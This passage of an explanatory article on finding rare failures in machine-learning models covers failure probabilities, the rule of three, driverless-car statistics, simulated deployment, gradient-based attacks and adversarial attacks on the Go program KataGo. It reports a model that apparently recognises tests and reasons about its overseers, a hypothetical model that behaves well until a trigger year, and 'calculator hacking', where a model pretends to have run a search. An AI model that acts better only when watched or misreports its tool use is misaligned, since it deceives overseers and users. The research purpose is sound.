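# Finding rare failures in machine-learning models and proving their absence

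## Failures, specifications and the two questions asked about them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to example data. Nobody wrote down the rules by which it turns an input into an output, so developers judge it mostly by running it on test inputs and using the error rate to predict how well it will perform in use. This works well for common errors but badly for an error that occurs once in a million uses. Ten thousand test inputs will most likely not trigger that error, so the model gets the same score as one that cannot make it at all.

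Work on such rare failures draws on several fields. Computer scientists have long tried to prove programs correct, statisticians have had methods for estimating very small probabilities since the early 1950s, and around 2013 machine-learning researchers began to search for inputs that fool an otherwise accurate model. *Algorithms for Validation*, a current textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers finding failures, estimating their probability and formal methods within one framework.

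### Models and their outputs

Most of the models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a function M with output M(x) for input x.

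A network that classifies images computes one score, called a logit, for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. A language model computes one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) have vocabularies of 48,262 tokens. The software that runs a language model picks the next token at random, giving token i a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the token's logit and T, the temperature, is a number that the operator sets.

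Temperature greatly affects how often rare outputs occur. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the harmful one's logit is 10 lower than the harmless one's. At T = 1 the software picks the harmful token about 4.5 times in 100,000. At T = 2 it does so about 7 times in 1,000, and at T = 0.5 about twice in a billion. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest logit, so the output no longer varies. Wu and Hilton used this setting in their experiments.

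At any temperature above zero, a language model can therefore pass on a prompt a thousand times and fail on the next draw. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues criticize current safety evaluations for focusing on which inputs produce harmful outputs and ignoring failures that arise from random sampling. The definitions below cover both sources of failure if the random draw is treated as part of the input.

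### Specifications and the failure probability

A specification states exactly which outputs count as failures, and for which inputs. In aviation, it can be a short formula. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the absence of a near mid-air collision this way: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A computer can check any simulated flight against this formula.

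For most tasks, correct behaviour is harder to specify. *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, by Mangal, Nori and Orso, points out that people use neural networks precisely where they have examples of correct behaviour but no logical statement of it. They can still write a partial specification, such as a requirement that small changes to the input cause only limited changes to the output. For language models, one workaround is to let a second model decide what counts as a failure. In an example from Wu and Hilton, GPT-4 is asked whether a piece of code contains bugs, and a reply ending in YES counts as a failure. This specification is exact, but it defines failure by GPT-4's verdict, which may differ from whether the code has a bug. Specifying failure gets harder as the stakes rise. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk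 in Neural Networks* assumes a "catastrophe detector" that has a reasonable chance of flagging every action leading to large-scale harm, which the group acknowledges it does not currently know how to build.

Given a specification, let C be the failure indicator, which equals 1 when the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. Let D be the input distribution, the probabilities with which one assumes that inputs occur. The failure probability is

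p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D.

The failure probability is the chance that one use of the model goes wrong. It depends on the model, the specification and the input distribution, and the distribution is often the least certain of the three. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, expect that the true input distribution will usually be unknown and suggest using a standard one instead. The resulting estimate may be accurate, but it applies to the standard distribution rather than the true one.

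A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The specification is that y must not exceed 8. Each ReLU equals either zero or the sum inside it, so y is always one of four expressions: 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, or the total of the last two, which is 2x₁. In each case the right one is the largest of the four, and so

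y = max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁).

The network therefore fails when x₁ is above 4, when x₁ + x₂ is above 8, or when x₁ − x₂ is above 8. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that x₁ exceeds 4 is about 3.2 in 100,000. The other two conditions together add less than one in 100 million, so p is also about 3.2 in 100,000, or one failure in about 31,600 uses.

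The square in which both inputs lie between −3 and 3 contains no failures, because none of the four expressions can exceed 6 there. About 0.5% of inputs fall outside it.

### How often, and whether at all

We can ask how often a model fails, or whether any input in a given region makes it fail. Answering the frequency question means computing a probability, which requires an input distribution. The existence question has a yes-or-no answer and requires only a region. The network in the running example fails with probability 3.2 in 100,000. The square from −5 to 5 contains a failing input, for instance x₁ = 4.1 and x₂ = 0, which gives y = 8.2. The square from −3 to 3 contains none.

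The answer to one question can be reassuring when the answer to the other is not. The result for the smaller square means that failures can only come from the 0.54% of inputs outside it, so p is at most 0.54%, a bound about 170 times the true value. A different network could match the running example everywhere inside the square and fail everywhere outside it. The same existence result would hold for that network, but it would fail about once in 185 uses.

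The opposite case, a tiny failure rate with failures close to almost every input, is better known. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first observed it in image classifiers, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stress that the change is small but intentionally the worst possible, and that the model gives its wrong answer with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "panda" but gives another label to a copy that a person cannot tell apart from it. Whether such an input exists within a given distance of a given photograph is an existence question about a very small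 region. If there is none within that distance, the network has local robustness at that photograph.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how much the two answers can differ. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. An attack that follows the gradient (the direction in which the network's error grows fastest) found a small damaging change for most images. For each vulnerable image, they tried 2,000 random changes at one, two, five and ten times the size of the damaging one. Even at the largest size, most random changes did not alter the label, although a person could hardly make out the aeroplane in one example picture.

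Their explanation is geometric. A random change spreads its length over thousands of directions, and very little of it points towards the boundary where the label flips. They prove this for a simple model in which each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, with centres a distance 2ε apart and a flat boundary midway between them. If points are uniform within the balls, then a change of length at most δ that produces a wrong label exists for at least a share

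1 − ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2)

of points (for δ between ε and 1 + ε), while a random change from the same range produces a wrong label with probability at most

(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, at least 98.9% of points have a damaging change within reach, and a random change does damage at most 4.2% of the time. For n = 196,608, a common size for larger images, the 4.2% limit falls to about 10⁻⁸⁸. These figures should not be applied to real classes of images, which are not uniform balls, but the experiment shows the same pattern. Sutton and colleagues describe such a classifier as deterministically unstable and probabilistically stable, and they conclude that adding random noise to test images is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

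Researchers disagree about which question deserves the effort. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue for asking how often a network fails rather than whether it can fail at all. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Any such network almost certainly makes some errors, so knowing that a failure exists doesn't help a manufacturer decide whether the car is fit for the road. Most applications also tolerate some level of risk. Mangal and colleagues add that, when nobody is attacking the network, a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable in practice.

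*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives an older argument, about hardware, for requiring correctness on every input. It considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, but its owner wants all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. A failure frequency is a good substitute for that knowledge if the assumed input distribution is close to the real one, but it is of little use against an opponent who chooses the inputs.

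### Finding a failure, estimating its probability, proving its absence

Three tasks correspond to these questions. Falsification searches for a counterexample, a concrete input on which the model breaks the specification. Failure probability estimation approximates p. Verification proves mathematically that the specification holds for every input in a stated region. Corso and colleagues also list a refinement of falsification, the search for the most likely failure. In the running example, the most likely failure lies at the edge of the failure region, next to x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, where the region comes closest to the centre of the bell curve.

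The single input (4.1, 0) refutes the claim that the running network's output never exceeds 8. Passed tests can prove such a claim only if they cover every possible input. Dijkstra calculated that testing every product on his multiplier would take more than 10,000 years, with 2⁵⁴ products at some tens of microseconds each. The running network, with each input stored in 32 bits, has up to 2⁶⁴ input pairs, about a thousand times as many. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration has to use the internal structure of the mechanism. The argument about the square from −3 to 3 used that structure, in the form of the formula for y, and needed no test runs.

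The lopsidedness holds for claims that some bad event never happens, which Corso and colleagues call safety properties. A finite test cannot refute a claim that something good will eventually happen, because the good event might still occur after the test stops. Mangal and colleagues observe that one violating input does not refute a probabilistic claim either, and that a proof for all inputs is more than such a claim requires. For example, if the requirement is that p stay below 1 in 10,000, the running network meets it despite the failure at (4.1, 0). The next section covers the statistical question of how much a run of passed tests can support a probabilistic claim.

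Success at one task also doesn't guarantee success at another. A counterexample shows that failures exist, but not how often they occur. Wu and Hilton give an example of the converse using SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate. Treating the function as random gives about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

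### Why very small probabilities matter

Even a small failure probability produces many failures when a model is used often. The running network's failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, so at a million uses a day it fails about 32 times a day. Angell and colleagues note that users query language models billions of times a day, and at that volume a one-in-a-billion behaviour appears daily.

The tolerable failure probability, p, is even lower for severe failures. The Alignment Research Center calls behaviour "catastrophic" only if it must never occur in the real world. If a system will handle a trillion requests over its lifetime, and its operator accepts a 1% chance that at least one ends in catastrophe, p can be at most about 10⁻¹⁴. Wu and Hilton observe that training may never push p that low, because a model may receive far more inputs in use than it did in training.

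These calculations assume that the inputs keep coming from D, but often they do not. If the average of x₁ in the running example moves from 0 to 2, p rises to about 2.3%, some 700 times its old value, even though the network is the same. An attacker who has found (4.1, 0) can submit it every time, which makes the failure rate 100%. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says the core reason for studying rare failures is that a shift in the inputs can make them much more likely.

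Failures can also occur without malice. The Alignment Research Center expects that ordinary users will enter inputs that no tester considered, and that attackers may search with more resources than the testers had. It also raises the possibility of an AI system that behaves well whenever its inputs suggest that it is in training. Hilton's example is a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure probability could be zero under a distribution of today's inputs. Wu and Hilton propose choosing D wide enough that every input the model could meet in deployment has some probability. However, a wide distribution gives each particular cause of failure only a small share of the total probability, so the probabilities to be estimated become even smaller.

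## What a run of tests without failures can show

Suppose a tester runs the model on n inputs drawn independently from the input distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the running network, where p is about 3.2 in 100,000, 10,000 tests all pass 73% of the time. The tester needs about 95,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

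### The rule of three

A real tester knows n and wants to learn about p. No number of passed tests forces p down to zero, but a clean run makes large values of p hard to believe. The usual convention is to reject every value under which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest value that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

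p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n independent tests without a failure. For n = 100 the rule gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6. The 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n after one observed failure and 7.8/n after three. For the network in the running example, 10,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is correct but more than nine times the true failure probability.

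The 95% means that a tester who applies the method to many models and reports every run will state a false bound at most 5% of the time. If twenty models each fail slightly more often than 3/n, on average one of them will pass all n tests, and a developer who releases that model because it passed will state a false bound.

For a machine that runs continuously, we count hours instead of tests. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the bound on λ is 3/t. Civil aviation commonly requires that a catastrophic failure of a critical system occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone takes 3 billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines at once. Calculations of this kind led Butler and Finelli (1993) to the conclusion in their title, *The Infeasibility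 of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The failure rates multiply only if the versions fail independently, and they argued that establishing this independence would take as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

Road deaths are frequent enough that a fleet of test cars could drive the miles needed to bound their rate. The American rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

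The driverless-taxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026). The distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's, but the record includes failures. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with serious injury or worse, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. This category combines deaths and serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the fleet meets the condition of no deaths. For serious crashes in general, three events in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, well below Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. The comparison is decisive because serious crashes are much more common than deaths, so fewer miles are enough to measure their rate.

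### How long a clean record will last

An operator usually wants a forecast: after t hours without a failure, how likely are another s hours without one? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, answered with Bayesian statistics, which requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before testing began. One way to express ignorance is to treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After t clean hours, the probability density of λ is then t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving s more hours over this density gives

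∫₀^∞ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

A system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, its chance of completing the next billion without failure is about one in a million. An operator who wants 95% confidence can predict failure-free operation for only the next t/19 hours.

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how it works, who built it and how similar systems have fared. In the simplest version of the model, this knowledge counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, so t + b replaces t in the formula. But for even odds of surviving the next billion hours after a 1,000-hour test, b must be almost a billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who has this much confidence after a feasible test must have had nearly all of it beforehand.

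A small change in the prior can make the same evidence look far stronger. Suppose a tester assigns a probability of one half to the model being perfect (p exactly 0) and spreads the other half evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. After n passes, the probability of perfection is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.99% for n = 10,000. Yet the running network, which isn't perfect, passes 10,000 tests more often than not. The calculated probability is so high because an even spread puts almost all its weight on large failure probabilities, which testing quickly rules out, and hardly any on values such as 3 in 100,000. Any grounds for thinking that p is 0 have to come from outside the test run, for example from a proof.

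### From "it passed" to "it is safe"

The rule of three supports a claim about a model in use only under these premises:

1. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.
2. The tests are independent of one another.
3. The model in use is the model that the tester tested.
4. The tester noticed every failure.

If all of these assumptions hold and n tests produce no failures, the failure probability p is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Whether a model with that p is safe still depends on how bad a failure is and how many people use the model.

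Tests rarely match use exactly. Waymo notes that its present cities have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, so Waymo's record is weak evidence about how the cars would drive on snowy country roads. Imperfectly matched tests can still give a bound. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure probability in use is at most k times the one in testing, and the bound becomes 3k/n. When k is 2, reaching the same bound therefore requires twice as many tests. If use includes a kind of input that testing never generates, no finite k exists and this method gives no bound.

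Tests of a language model can fail to represent real use because the model can recognise them as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% and 76% of transcripts, compared with 0.12% in real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind only gives a more precise measure of how it behaves in tests.

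A model's ability to recognise a test when asked doesn't mean it will act on that recognition, and the copy's reasoning pointed mostly to obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The better reply is to remove the cues. When Williams and colleagues built tests out of real conversations, the share that the copy labelled as tests fell to 5.1%. That makes it less likely that the model is changing its behaviour for the tester, though it could still react to some difference that this kind of detector misses.

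Testers can easily lose independence by counting repeated runs of the same prompt as separate tests. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each and gets 10,000 passes. If failure depends only on the prompt, the repeats add no information, and the bound on the share of failing prompts is 3%, not the 0.03% that 10,000 independent passes would give. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adds that repeated outputs may be correlated through the servers that produce them. Still, independence is the premise, of the four, that the tester can control most. If the tester draws each prompt at random from the input distribution and counts prompts rather than runs, the results are independent even when all the failures are in one small part of the input space.

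Developers also keep changing their models. Waymo approves each software release separately, so its miles belong to a series of different programs. A repair also restarts the count, and passing the old tests afterward mainly shows that the repair worked on those inputs. Waymo argues that its road record checks the process by which it approves releases, so if past releases did well after passing, the next one probably will too. That is a fair argument about a typical release, but a good average can hide a bad release. There is some reason to worry about this in language models, because Williams and colleagues measured a rise in "calculator hacking" from 11 to 35 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Rates also drifted within the life of a single model, often by more than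 they changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions at the time.

A checker that overlooks failures weakens the bound. If it catches a share r of them, a clean run shows only that r·p is at most 3/n, so p may be as high as 3/(rn). If it can never recognise a kind of failure, r is zero for that kind and the run puts no limit on its rate. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, considers current crash reporting inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Waymo replies that federal rules oblige it to report even minor contacts, and that it is highly unlikely to have missed an injury crash. Underreporting is greater for human drivers, with about 32% of injury crashes never reported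 to the police, according to the government estimate that Waymo uses.

Harm done by text is harder to notice than a collision. Broadwater used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge 72,620 outputs and reviewed 100 of the judgments by hand. Even if all 100 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, which is 30,000 times a failure probability of one in a million. A tester can estimate r by planting known failures and counting how many the checker finds, but planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

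### Repeating the same prompt

The expected number of failures is the number of queries times p, the probability that a query fails. This holds even if failures are not independent, although Broadwater presents the formula as requiring independence. Dependence affects how the failures cluster. After a million tests without a failure, p could still be as high as 3 in a million, which at a billion queries a day means up to 3,000 expected failures daily.

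Broadwater's accelerated prompt stress testing is based on a practice in electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat and vibration so that weaknesses appear sooner. The tester runs each prompt many times, including at higher sampling temperatures, and estimates the prompt's failure probability from the share of bad outputs. The experiment tested four models on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. At temperature 0, each prompt ran 3 times to imitate an ordinary benchmark and 100 times for the stress test.

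Two small open models scored almost the same on the ordinary version, 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.978 for Gemma 3N. The stress test gave 7,821 expected failures per 100,000 queries for GPT-OSS and 19,504 for Gemma. The queries come from a set of prompts chosen for risk, so the figures don't describe everyday use. They also depend on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were replies that neither gave clearly harmful content nor explicitly refused. If only harmful content counts, the figures fall to 1,262 for GPT-OSS and 5,361 for Gemma.

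Broadwater's numbers don't quite support the conclusion that shallow testing hid the difference between the models. An average over 3 samples per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100, so the two should roughly agree when they use the same prompts, temperature and scoring. Converted to benchmark scores, Broadwater's labels from the stress test give about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. The gaps between these and the original benchmark scores are too large for chance, so something other than the number of samples must explain most of them.

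Repeated sampling does help identify prompts that occasionally fail. A prompt that draws a bad output 5% of the time has an 86% chance of producing none in 3 independent samples, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 100. Even 100 samples without a failure only bound a prompt's failure probability at 3%, which is why some studies of rare harmful outputs, covered in a later section, draw 10,000 samples per prompt.

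### Simulating a deployment

Stress testing takes its prompts as given, so it can't estimate how often failures will occur across ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate this rate before release. They sampled real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing disallowed sexual content. After release, they ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the rates. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. They excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files.

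OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Over three releases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's established test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

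Overall, simulation did about as well as the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The researchers' main hypothesis, registered in advance, was that simulation would do better. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Where a warning would have mattered, in the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, simulation was closer in 8.

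The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, which removes any difference in what users ask. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. Outsiders can't access OpenAI's logs, but the method also worked to some extent on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error there was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold on recent private data.

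Even with simulation, the sample size limits how rare a failure a clean run can rule out. When Williams and colleagues checked real GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would notice a kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled items, the lowest frequency that a clean audit could exclude was 2.9 in 100,000. This limit is 20/n, where n is the number of items, compared with 3/n for a perfect observer looking for a single kind of failure. A behaviour as rare as the failure of the network in the running example would have a frequency only just above the limit.

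OpenAI puts the limit of the forecasts at about one failure in 200,000 messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit as a reason to develop other methods. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and the simulation would need 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of showing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the bias afterwards. Other researchers extrapolate from small test sets, as a later section explains. Replaying more old conversations will not reveal failures that come from a new model's abilities if those conversations never use them.

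## Searching for failures

The network in the running example fails on only about one in 31,600 randomly drawn inputs. Falsification instead searches for failing inputs, using the result of each test to choose the next one. Because the inputs are no longer drawn at random, the share of tests that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate. A search may return a thousand failing inputs that are all versions of one failure no user will ever encounter.

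### A score to follow

If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", the search cannot distinguish a pass that is close to failure from one that is far from it. The network in the running example passes at (1.5, 0.5), where y is 3, and at (3.5, 0.5), where y is 7. The failure indicator is 0 at both points, even though the second is closer to the limit of 8. A graded score solves this problem. In this example, y itself can serve as the score, since higher values are closer to failure.

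For aircraft, Corso and colleagues describe the miss distance, the separation at the closest approach, as a common choice of score. They also describe robustness, a general way to turn a formal specification into a number. Robustness is positive while the system complies, shrinks as the system nears a violation and turns negative once a violation occurs. For the near mid-air collision rule, the robustness at any moment is the larger of (horizontal separation − 500 feet) and (vertical separation − 100 feet), and the score is the lowest value during the flight.

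A graded score can still guide the search poorly. If two aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally, the robustness is 1,500 whether they are 90 or 900 feet apart vertically, so the score gives the search no signal to bring their altitudes closer. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the score, and describe rescaling them as one fix. For text, the second model that judges whether a reply is a failure can also grade how bad it is.

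### Projected gradient descent

When the tester can see inside the model and the score is differentiable, the search can follow the gradient. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The search starts at a point in the allowed region and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each input.
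2. Move every input by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the score.
3. If the new point lies outside the allowed region, replace it with the nearest point inside (the projection).

In a common version for images, the region contains every picture whose pixel values all lie within some small distance ε of the original's.

In the running example, let the region be the square from −5 to 5, let α be 2 and start at (1.5, 0.5). Both ReLU units are active there, so y = 2x₁ = 3 and the gradient is (2, 0). The first step therefore changes only x₁ and leads to (3.5, 0.5), where y is 7. The second step would lead to (5.5, 0.5), which is outside the region, so the projection moves it back to (5, 0.5), where y is 10 and the network fails. The search finds a failure in two steps, compared with thousands of draws for random sampling.

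The same search does not move from (−2, 1). Both units output zero there, and small changes to the input leave them at zero, so the gradient is (0, 0). The gradient is zero in the same way across a quarter of the square. If every start outside that region reaches the failure, a single random start has a 25% chance of missing it, and ten independent starts all miss it about once in a million attempts.

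Flat regions have misled researchers in practice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers. Seven worked largely by making the gradient useless to an attacker, without removing the failures. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

### Searching for likely failures

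The search above ended at (5, 0.5), but a draw of x₁ at 5 or above happens only once in about 3.5 million uses. In a square from −50 to 50, the same procedure could end at x₁ = 50, and a draw at least that large has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. That point is a correct counterexample to the specification, but repairing it would waste effort if inputs really do come from the bell curve. A search guided only by the severity of the failure tends to find such improbable points because the most extreme inputs often score best.

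One correction is to subtract a penalty for improbable inputs. For the running network, the search could maximise

y − λ(x₁² + x₂²)/2,

where the second term is λ times the logarithm of the bell curve's density, apart from a constant. The best point is x₁ = 2/λ, x₂ = 0. With λ = 0.4 the search ends at x₁ = 5, and with λ = 0.49 it ends just past the edge of the failure region at x₁ = 4.08. With λ = 1 it settles at x₁ = 2, where y is 4, and reports no failure at all. Corso and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no λ. Until the search finds a failure it follows the safety score, and after that it ranks failing inputs only by their probability.

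Adaptive stress testing applies the same idea to failures that develop over time. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. A simulated encounter has many time steps, with a disturbance at each, such as a change in how a pilot flies. Ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps would give 10⁵⁰ sequences, far too many to try.

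The method treats choosing disturbances as a game against the collision avoidance system. The search gets a bonus for a near mid-air collision and loses points in proportion to the miss distance if the encounter ends without one. At each step, the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability is added to the score, which is a small penalty for ordinary events and a large one for very unlikely ones. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the sequence with the highest total is a likely route to a collision. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences, averages the scores of those that begin the same way, and returns more often to the promising beginnings. The method needs control of the simulator's random numbers but no access to the system's internals.

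The results are only as realistic as the disturbance probabilities. Even likely failures can be uninformative, such as when a simulated car crashes because another driver ran a red light. Corso and colleagues cite work by Qin and others that penalises disturbances in which other road users break traffic laws.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, was a hard program to find failures in because it had learned by playing against itself, which is already a kind of search for its own weaknesses. This training took more than 15,000 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not read the network's weights.

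An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo and learn little from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version each time it won often enough. After 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against the newest network playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

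Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring was about to be captured. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% against the unmodified program at ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts learned the method and used it themselves, and *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs that are vulnerable to it.

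The developer of KataGo responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result along with two defences of their own. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. After further training against the new network, at 8% of the computing cost of the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. Their own first defence alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds, and new adversaries still beat the final network:

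| Network under attack | Adversary's method | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of repair | An elongated ring, found by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

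The other defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. The repairs had some effect, and the last adversary in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions. But each repair worked much better against the rings that the network had trained on than against new ones, although a person who understands one ring can easily defend against the others. Training also doesn't push an adversary to find a second weakness while the first still wins, so each attack reveals only one variant.

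The same thing happened with error correction in quantum computers. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining cut successful attacks on one weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new search, started from scratch, then found a different weak point.

### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to push failures close to zero on a narrow language task. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which someone was harmed. Contractors searched for harmful passages that the classifier let through, partly with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team then retrained the classifier on those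 passages.

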